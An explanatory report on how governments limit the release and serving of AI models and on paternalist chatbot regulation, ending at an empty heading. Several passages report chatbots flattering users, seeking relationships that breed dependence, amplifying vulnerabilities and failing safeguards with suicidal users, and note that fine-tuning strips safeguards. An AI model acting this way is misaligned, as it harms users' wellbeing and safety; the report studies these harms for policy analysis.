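# Government limits on who may release or serve powerful AI models, and the comparison with tobacco and other hazardous products

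## Ways of releasing and serving a model, and whom a limit protects

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text, code or images on request. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The organisation that trains a model is called its developer. For most of the field's short history, developers alone decided whether to publish the weights, keep them private and sell access over the internet, or offer nothing to the public.

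Governments now take part in deciding who may release, serve or use AI models. In June 2026 the United States required one company to obtain a licence before it offered two of its models to foreigners. China has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack infrastructure, and some legislatures restrict who may use a chatbot. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. People often compare AI models with tobacco, medicines and firearms, which sellers may offer only under conditions set by law. How well the comparison fits depends partly on how the product reaches a user, who can still control it afterwards, and whom it harms.

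### From the developer to the user

Suppose a company has finished training a model called Heron, and a bookkeeper wants to use it.

She can open the developer's own chat app, which sends her question to computers that the developer owns or rents. Heron generates a reply there, and only the reply travels back. Because the weights stay with the developer, it can scan the conversation, as far as its privacy terms allow, and use filters to block certain requests before they reach the model. It can also replace Heron with a newer version for every user at once, close the bookkeeper's account, or switch the service off. Withdrawal can happen within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers.

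The developer keeps the same powers when it sells access through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to Heron. But it may know less about the user, because the account it sees belongs to that company.

Many businesses instead use a cloud host, a company that rents out computing and sells access to models that others have trained. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through its Bedrock service. Heron's developer gives the host a copy of the model, which the host runs on its own machines. According to an expert's answer to the question *Does the EU Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 inference profile send prompts* on AWS's customer forum, AWS keeps one account per developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access to the account. The developer does not see the prompts or the replies.

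Monitoring then falls to the host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that the company keeps the traffic of some models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse, and does not pass it to the developers. Some developers make human review a condition of access, and AWS then does the reviewing. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described an exception in June 2026, when customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and allowed human review. AWS's documentation now labels that mode "legacy".

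On this route, the developer still trains new versions of Heron, but the host must install them. The host deals with the bookkeeper and can refuse her. It can also switch off its copy of Heron, while the developer can shut down that copy only if its contract gives it the right to. A government that wants Heron off the market must act against both companies, which may be in different countries, or rely on one to bind the other.

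If the developer publishes Heron's weights, neither company is involved in running the model. The developer uploads the files to a distributor such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, and the bookkeeper's firm runs Heron on its own computer, so nobody outside the firm sees the conversations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts from over 30 countries and international bodies, lists this privacy among the benefits of open-weight models. It also stresses that people who can't afford to train a model can adapt one, for example to a minority language.

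The firm can alter Heron as it likes, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that fine-tuning can bypass a model's built-in safeguards at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but may struggle to enforce it. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

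That independence attracts some customers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that after the June cut-off the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

### Between closed and open

Actual releases fall at more points than these three. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, with examples. Flamingo, at the closed end, is a Google model that outsiders cannot use. People can use Midjourney's image generator only through a particular application. Anthropic's Claude 4 also accepts requests from other companies' software, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights. Next are models that anyone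 can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The most open releases also include the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

People often call any downloadable model "open source". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reserves that term for models whose developers release the code, training data and weights, and uses "open-weight" when they release only the weights. Scientists need the code and training data to reproduce a model, but people who only want to run or modify it don't, so the important distinction for anyone trying to limit supply is between hosted access and download.

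A developer can release the weights of one model and withhold those of the next, or the reverse. Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that the company had released its latest flagship without the weights.

The 2025 paper *Beyond Release* also distinguishes a model's release from people's access to it. Most people cannot use a published model that needs costly machines and expert knowledge. *Beyond Release* points out that a simple interface can let a malicious person with few computer skills use an open or a closed model.

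### Why nobody can recall published weights

A recall works when the seller can find the goods, or when the goods cannot work without the seller. Neither is true of downloadable model weights. Each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off. Anyone who has a copy can duplicate it perfectly at almost no cost, and no register records who has one. Fine-tuned versions are different files, often under new names, so a search for the original will not find them.

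A distributor can make a model harder to get by deleting its own listing. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but that determined ones can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies continued to circulate.

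Commentators disagree about how much the remaining barrier is worth. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that opponents of gun control use the same argument, and that a safety review means little unless there is a way to restrict the models that fail it. The dispute is partly about different users, since Peng's point is strong for a well-equipped foreign hacking group and weaker for a curious teenager. The largest models also need many specialised chips, so many people use open-weight models through a host, and a government can give orders to a host. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose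 control once they publish a model's weights, but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Stolen model weights would be as hard to retrieve as published ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

Governments can limit a hosted model after launch, once evidence of harm appears, and lift the limit if the evidence turns out to be weak. But a limit on publishing weights is fully effective only if it is in place before the upload, when governments have the least evidence.

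### What a limit controls, and when it applies

Limits can specify who may release a model, who may serve it, which models the rule covers, which customers may have them, and on what conditions.

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to release a model. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Rules about serving models also apply to the companies that host them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the June order unprecedented because it covered providing access to models as well as the models themselves, which left cloud companies unsure how the order applied to them.

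A government needs some measure of danger to decide which models to cover. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking and defensive skills (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). China seems to be moving toward several tiers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, models with frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country.

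A limit on customers can be a list of permitted organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described a letter of 26 June that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. Conditions vary the most. They include keeping records of conversations, screening requests, and removing dangerous functions, as Tencent did with the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Developers already impose many such conditions on their own customers through what researchers call structured access, in which they offer a model only through an interface where they can enforce their policies, monitor use and revoke permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers of access, which would turn a company's terms of service into public rules.

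Any of these limits can apply before or after release. A permission requirement, also called licensing, makes it unlawful to release or serve a model until an authority approves, so official delay has the same effect as refusal. A duty to disclose lets the developer go ahead, but it must hand over or publish information such as test results. Under liability, people act first and answer in court later if they cause harm. Executive Order 14409 relies on liability for hackers, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

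Liability requires an identifiable wrongdoer, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should answer when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Requiring permission is the only one of these instruments that can stop an irreversible upload of model weights. But it also holds back models that would have done no damage, so developers lose sales and users have to wait.

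Voluntary schemes make it harder to distinguish pre-release review from licensing. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. In an October article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) nevertheless described the system as licensing in fact, and noted that the administration had not yet published the framework.

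### Users, third parties and the state

A limit on Heron may protect its users from the model, other people from its users, or the state from hostile users and foreign rivals. A rule that helps one of these groups can seriously harm another.

A privacy law that forbade hosts to store conversations would benefit the bookkeeper but might harm the victims of hackers, because Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A ban on publishing Heron's weights would have the opposite effect. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A ban on publishing such models would aim to protect targets like these, but it would burden a clinic that wanted to adapt Heron for medical notes without sending patients' records to an outside server.

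The June order aimed to protect the state, and users lost access as a result. It applied to foreign nationals, but Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. The Commerce Department later withdrew the order after reassessing "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), the danger that a product reaches people the controls aim to exclude.

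Governments justified most of the controls they imposed or proposed on frontier models in 2026 by the risk of harm to third parties and national security. China's draft export ban concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, government networks and military targets. Executive Order 14409 is meant to defend government systems and bring better security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It has no provision on harm to a model's user. That kind of harm is covered mainly by chatbot laws, many of which single out minors.

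## Reasons for and against limiting supply to protect users

A law that protects people from a chatbot they choose to use restricts the same people it protects, so it needs a different justification from a law against hacking tools. Debates about such laws often start from the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. People may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him.

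Mill did not extend this freedom to children. He also thought that an official could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man did not want to fall into the river. If the bridge might collapse but was not certain to, the official should warn the man and let him decide, unless he was a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly. Later philosophers, notably Joel Feinberg, distinguished soft paternalism, which protects people whose choice is uninformed or impaired, from hard paternalism, which overrides an informed adult's choice for that adult's own good. Mill's exceptions fit soft paternalism, and he rejected hard paternalism.

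The table applies these ideas to some possible limits on AI. Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or romantic partner.

| Limit | Whom it protects | Who bears the cost | Ground for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the release of a model that helps attackers break into hospitals | Hospitals and their patients | The developer and lawful users | Harm principle |
| Age limit on companion chatbots | Minors | Minors who benefit, and adults who must prove their age | Soft paternalism |
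| Interrupting a chat when the user seems suicidal | Users in crisis | Users whom the system flags by mistake | Soft paternalism |
| Warning about dependence | Users who do not know the risk | Developers, slightly | Soft paternalism, and Mill would accept it |
| Withdrawing companion chatbots from all adults | Adults who would come to harm | Adults who benefit | Hard paternalism, unless most users are uninformed or impaired |

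The exception in the last row matters most. If most adults do not understand the risk, or have become too dependent to choose freely, a broad limit can count as soft paternalism. Whether either condition holds is partly an empirical question.

### Whether users can judge the risks

People often ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know well, which makes its mistakes hard to spot. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) treats a market failure as the economic precondition for legal intervention. A standard example is a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Sarel and a co-author had found that ChatGPT invented some of its academic sources. An experienced researcher could check whether a source existed, but that took effort and possibly expertise. Sarel also acknowledged that the models might improve fast enough to make intervention unnecessary.

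Medical advice raises the same problem with higher stakes. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a test in which 16 physicians graded 888 answers from four chatbots to questions written in the style of real patients. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The test did not measure how many patients would have acted on the unsafe answers.

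Flattery may be harder to notice than a factual error. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with different versions of a chatbot, including one that affirmed their views and one that stayed neutral. At the end, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. The effect is small, and the two groups spent about as much time with other people, but it is causal because the versions were assigned at random.

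In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Participants chose after short conversations, with no warning about the effect on their social lives, so a soft paternalist can call the choice uninformed. But many might choose the same chatbot after a warning, and Mill would then let them use it.

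Developers may have reasons to supply what people like at first. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically train models on preferences people express after a single interaction. In their four-week trial, participants rated a warm, "relationship-seeking" chatbot 11 points more engaging than a reserved one on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Training on first impressions therefore rewards warmth that loses some of its appeal over time. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

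That trend fits the claim that companies profit from engagement, but it doesn't establish their motive. The incentive also depends on how a company earns money. A company that sells advertising gains from every extra hour of conversation, while one that charges a flat subscription pays for the extra computing and gains only if attachment keeps customers from cancelling.

### Loneliness and dependence

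*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

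The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small advantages for the voice chatbots. The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The first version also showed that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less in contact with others, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more.

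Every participant in that trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people are better or worse off with a chatbot than without one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes this as a wider gap, with little research estimating the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical questions. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members reported more in-person contact. Some had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from a chatbot. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after access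 returned, among the 442 people who answered the follow-up. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or wider well-being, and working time did not change.

The trial is good evidence that losing access can make some people slightly less lonely, but it has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, against 14% of the two-week group, although estimates that corrected for this were similar. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who valued or depended on it most. Each also lost access while friends and colleagues kept theirs, which would not happen under a limit on everyone. Zhao and colleagues doubt that complete abstention would be practical or desirable.

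Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to chatbots with different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers compared how much each person liked the chatbot with how much the person wanted it, measured by how sad they felt when conversations ended. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a reserved one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics.

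This is causal evidence that design affects attachment, but the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. Relationship-seeking behaviour had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being over the four-week trial, though a trial that short would not detect harm that attachment might cause over years.

The evidence on longer use is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less human contact. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 people in which using chatbots at the start was not linked to less loneliness at the end. But *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. None of this evidence can fully separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people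 use them.

### Children and people in crisis

Soft paternalism is easiest to justify for children and people in crisis, but there is little controlled evidence about them. Kirk and colleagues enrolled only adults, and the average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was about 40, so neither trial provides much evidence about fourteen-year-olds. Researchers also can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might harm them.

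Many vulnerable people already use chatbots for support. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for this purpose at least once. Those who had done so in the past month were about twice as likely to have significant symptoms of depression. 24tv.ua's *Молодежь все чаще обращается к ИИ вместо психологов*, a Russian-language report on the same survey, adds the researchers' caution that this does not prove causation, since people who are already depressed may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Recent users were also more likely to have turned to friends and family, which counts against the idea that chatbots simply replace them.

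OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). At 900 million users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The figure includes people at risk for any reason, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful.

NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist", while her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that chatbots appeal to people who feel they are a burden on others, because a chatbot is free, always available and does not judge, but that its safeguards can start to fail. The case shows that someone can tell a chatbot they are suicidal without anyone who could act on it finding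 out. It does not show whether she would have told someone else without the chatbot.

Tests of the chatbots themselves give more reason for concern. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) describes an audit of 810 conversations in which chatbots often amplified psychological vulnerabilities. Such audits measure what chatbots write, not how often users are harmed by it. SmarterArticles reports that a review of 119 papers on mental health harms identified 22 types of harm, but found that the rates for several causes, including false statements and flattery, were unclear.

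A limit that covered only therapy apps would miss many of these users. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people disclose distress to general-purpose chatbots while using them for everyday questions or writing. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% of the people who had used AI for companionship or emotional support had used general-purpose products.

### What users would lose

Some trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a companion chatbot daily for a week, and after the conversations they were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Participants also underestimated beforehand how much the conversations would help. So users can underestimate chatbots as well as overestimate them, and an uninformed person may use one too little.

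Such results depend heavily on the comparison group. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cautions that in a trial like this one the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

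Chatbots built for treatment have done better. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which adults with clinically significant symptoms improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. A waiting list offers no attention, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of having something to turn to. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained fall in distress after a single chatbot session, compared with only filling in questionnaires.

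Permitting only tested therapy chatbots might help users less than trials suggest, because *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that people use self-guided mental health tools much less in ordinary life than in trials. In the American survey of young adults, 58% of those who had used chatbots for support valued being able to reach them at any time, and 36% mentioned the lower price compared with therapy. In a University of Bath survey described in RTTNews' *Study Reveals Growing Use Of AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (2026), students with very low well-being or a declared disability were especially likely to use AI for mental health support. The people a limit is most meant to protect may therefore also lose the most from it.

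Huddleston, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a wider case against bans. She says that chatbots describe surroundings to people with impaired sight and help some autistic people with arguments between friends. She also doubts that a law can separate good chatbots from bad ones in advance. An exception for educational products might cover a dedicated tutoring program but miss a student who uses a general-purpose chatbot for tutoring. She cites a survey of 1,006 users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Like the reports of deaths, these accounts have no comparison group, and Huddleston accepts that they prove little by themselves.

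Withdrawing a chatbot can also distress people who have grown attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the last week, as participants faced losing the chatbot. *CoMPASS* cites research on an online community of people with AI partners, some of whom grieved when a company replaced one version of a model with another. A limit on new users avoids the distress that a sudden withdrawal causes people who are already dependent.

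A further analysis of Fang and colleagues' trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), gives some support to the argument from autonomy. If its title is right, trials that assign people to emotional conversations understate the benefit to those who seek them out. But according to the full title, AI support also shifts preferences in people who did not choose it. A person's later wish for more may therefore partly result from earlier exposure, which makes it a weaker guide to what they would have wanted without that exposure.

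### Remedies that restrict less

Even a soft paternalist should prefer the mildest measure that works, since the aim is to correct whatever impairs a person's choice. Huddleston lists several mild measures, including parental controls, which OpenAI and Meta have announced, and a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. She gives no measurements of how well these work.

Warnings are most useful when users lack information. A patient warned that a chatbot's medical answers may be unsafe can check them with a doctor. Warnings are less suited to preventing dependence. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study knew they were talking to AI, and many became attached anyway. Still, warnings place almost no burden on informed adults, so they are easy to justify even if they help only a few people.

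Parental controls don't restrict adults, and they let each family choose its own limits. But they protect only children whose parents know about them and switch them on, and a child can avoid them by using a second account. They also burden parents, who must do the supervising, and teenagers who want to ask about something they can't raise at home.

Safer defaults could reach more people because users get the milder product unless they ask for something else. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that users might give up little. Participants grew to like the more reserved chatbots over the month and rated them about as helpful as the friendly ones. The coldest version was still a poor choice, since 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, against 2% to 3.5% for the others. A default can also leave adults free to choose a warmer version, but it binds only where a company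 controls the product. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can change or remove it.

### A worked balance

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for a limit to help users. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that each user gains b from a chatbot and that a share p also suffers a loss h. A limit prevents a share r of that harm and deprives a share d of users of their gain. Averaged over all users, it prevents harm worth r·p·h and costs d·b, so it helps them on balance when

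r·p·h > d·b

Suppose one user in a thousand comes to harm (p = 0.1%), and the harm is 500 times as large as an ordinary user's gain (h = 500b). Suppose also that the limit prevents half the harm (r = 50%), but a fifth of users lose their gain (d = 20%). The limit then prevents 0.5 × 0.001 × 500b = 0.25b of harm per user and removes 0.20b of gain, so users are slightly better off overall. If the harm is only 300 times the gain, the limit prevents 0.15b of harm and still removes 0.20b of gain, so users are worse off overall.

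The limit can do more good than harm if it applies only to the users most at risk. If h is still 300b and a tenth of users, say those under 18, suffer half of all the harm, their risk is 0.5%. For them, the limit prevents 0.75b of harm per person, at a loss of 0.20b. The other nine-tenths have a risk of about 0.06%, so the limit would prevent only about 0.08b of harm per person, for the same loss. But limiting only those under 18 requires checking users' ages. If the burden of proving their age, in trouble or lost privacy, exceeds about 0.06b for each older user, the advantage disappears.

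A milder remedy can also have a larger net benefit than a stricter one. A safer default applied to everyone might prevent only 20% of the harm but deprive 2% of users of their gain. With h = 500b, it prevents 0.10b of harm and removes 0.02b of gain, for a net benefit of 0.08b, against 0.05b for the stricter limit. With h = 300b, it still has a net benefit, while the stricter limit does not.

Nobody has measured the real values well. OpenAI's 0.15% counts users who show signs of suicidal intent, not users whom a chatbot has harmed, so it is not p. Kirk and colleagues' one in 23 is much larger than the invented p, but the loss to each of those people may be slight. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial gave up AI for $40 a week, which suggests they valued it at no more than that, but the trial did not include people who would have refused that price.

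The formula also assumes that the users who lose access had an average gain. If they cannot afford a therapist and have nobody else to talk to, the loss is higher than d·b. A limit that passes the test may still be hard paternalism. Mill would reject it for adults who understand the risk, even if the total benefit to users were large.

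## Age limits, bans and lawsuits over chatbots

Legislators who want to protect people from chatbots have mostly stayed within the limits Mill set. They restrict what companies may offer minors, and for adults they usually require only a notice and a plan for emergencies. Their laws mainly apply to companies that offer hosted access, which can check ages and interrupt conversations.

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, after several widely publicized deaths of users. One was the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had exchanged romantic messages with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personas.

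### Blocking access and regulating the relationship

Fraser and colleagues group the rules by what they regulate. "Locks" keep some people out, usually by age. "Blocks" stop a chatbot from producing certain content, such as encouragement of suicide. Relational rules concern how the chatbot treats its user over time, for example whether it encourages dependence or steers a distressed person towards human help. Audits, reports and complaint procedures hold companies accountable for following all of these rules.

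Relational rules address harm that builds up over many messages. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely man every evening that it understands him better than his friends do. A content filter would not catch any of those sentences, and an age limit would not help him because he is 40. Fraser and colleagues think that age limits and content filters are necessary but insufficient, and they propose a general duty of care on top of specific rules. They analysed legal texts and company policies, and did not measure whether any rule reduces harm. One of them has an honorary advisory role with Australia's online safety regulator, whose code they consider the most balanced.

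Their most developed example of relational rules is OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT is supposed to respond to signs of delusion or emotional reliance, and OpenAI can move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model. But no outsider can enforce this policy, and OpenAI admits it struggles to detect distress reliably. When users objected to a less emotional ChatGPT, the company restored the intimate features.

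### California's and New York's first laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. It defines these chatbots by what they can do, covering systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT has many other uses, so Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law appears to cover it.

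New York's law is narrower. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, and Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT. This matters because Kirk and colleagues found that most people who use AI for companionship have used general-purpose products.

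Both states require a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Fox Rothschild, another law firm, explains that New York requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine. California requires that reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the operator knows are minors. For everyone else, it requires a notice only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. California operators must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for known minors. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state how often they referred users to crisis services.

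Neither law bars anyone from using chatbots, and both place little burden on users. The reminders may do little good, because many of Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached to what they knew was a machine. SB 243 is also weak because a company that never asks users' ages knows of few minors and so owes few of the additional duties.

### A veto, Adam's Law and a ban on toys

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbot would not engage in sexual conversation or encourage self-harm. No developer can promise that a model will never produce a particular kind of reply, so the condition might have amounted to a ban. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis,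 Newsom called such interactions abhorrent but objected that the bill could "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for minors.

He promised another bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with a much longer list, according to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026). Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027.

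An operator must either determine a user's age, normally from an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, or give every user the protections meant for children. It must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The default settings for a child's account turn off push notifications and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. They also turn off memory of past conversations, with some flexibility from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings, and a parent can also block a child under 16 from using the chatbot.

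The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively, claiming to have feelings, or discouraging the child from taking breaks or confiding in an adult. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis helpline.

These duties apply in full only to operators that admit children. A company that bars them needs little more than an age check and a published description of it. Newsom rejected a ban in 2025, but Adam's Law may still lead companies to bar children themselves, because exclusion is cheaper than audits, parental controls and possible lawsuits. A sixteen-year-old who uses a chatbot for chemistry homework would then lose access to it. Adults are also affected if an operator chooses to treat everyone as a child, because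 the two-hour limit then applies to them until the operator knows they are adults.

OpenAI and Pinterest supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis records opposition from trade associations, including an objection that compliance costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The final text exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from the independent audits until 2032.

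The timetable may leave a gap in protections for minors. The section that removes SB 243's protections for users known to be minors has no delayed start date, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. If this section does too, operators will have no specific duty between January and July 2027 to remind minors to take breaks or to keep sexual images from them.

Newsom also signed SB 867, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. Legislators changed the definition of a toy several times. The bill first covered toys for children 12 or younger, and a later version covered toys for anyone under 18. The final wording, given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers physical products for play by children under 16. The ban expires on 1 January 2031. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, a press release from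 his office, Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, says that researchers had found AI toys discussing sexually explicit topics in depth.

The toy ban is stricter than Adam's Law, since even a parent who has read about the risks cannot buy the toy in California. But the ban is temporary and covers only toys, so a seven-year-old may still use a chatbot on a tablet if its operator admits children. Fox Rothschild questions whether a moratorium on a product that is merely capable of misuse is an effective way to regulate. One answer is that young children can't judge such a toy at all, and that four years gives manufacturers time to build safer ones.

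### Proposals in Congress and the states

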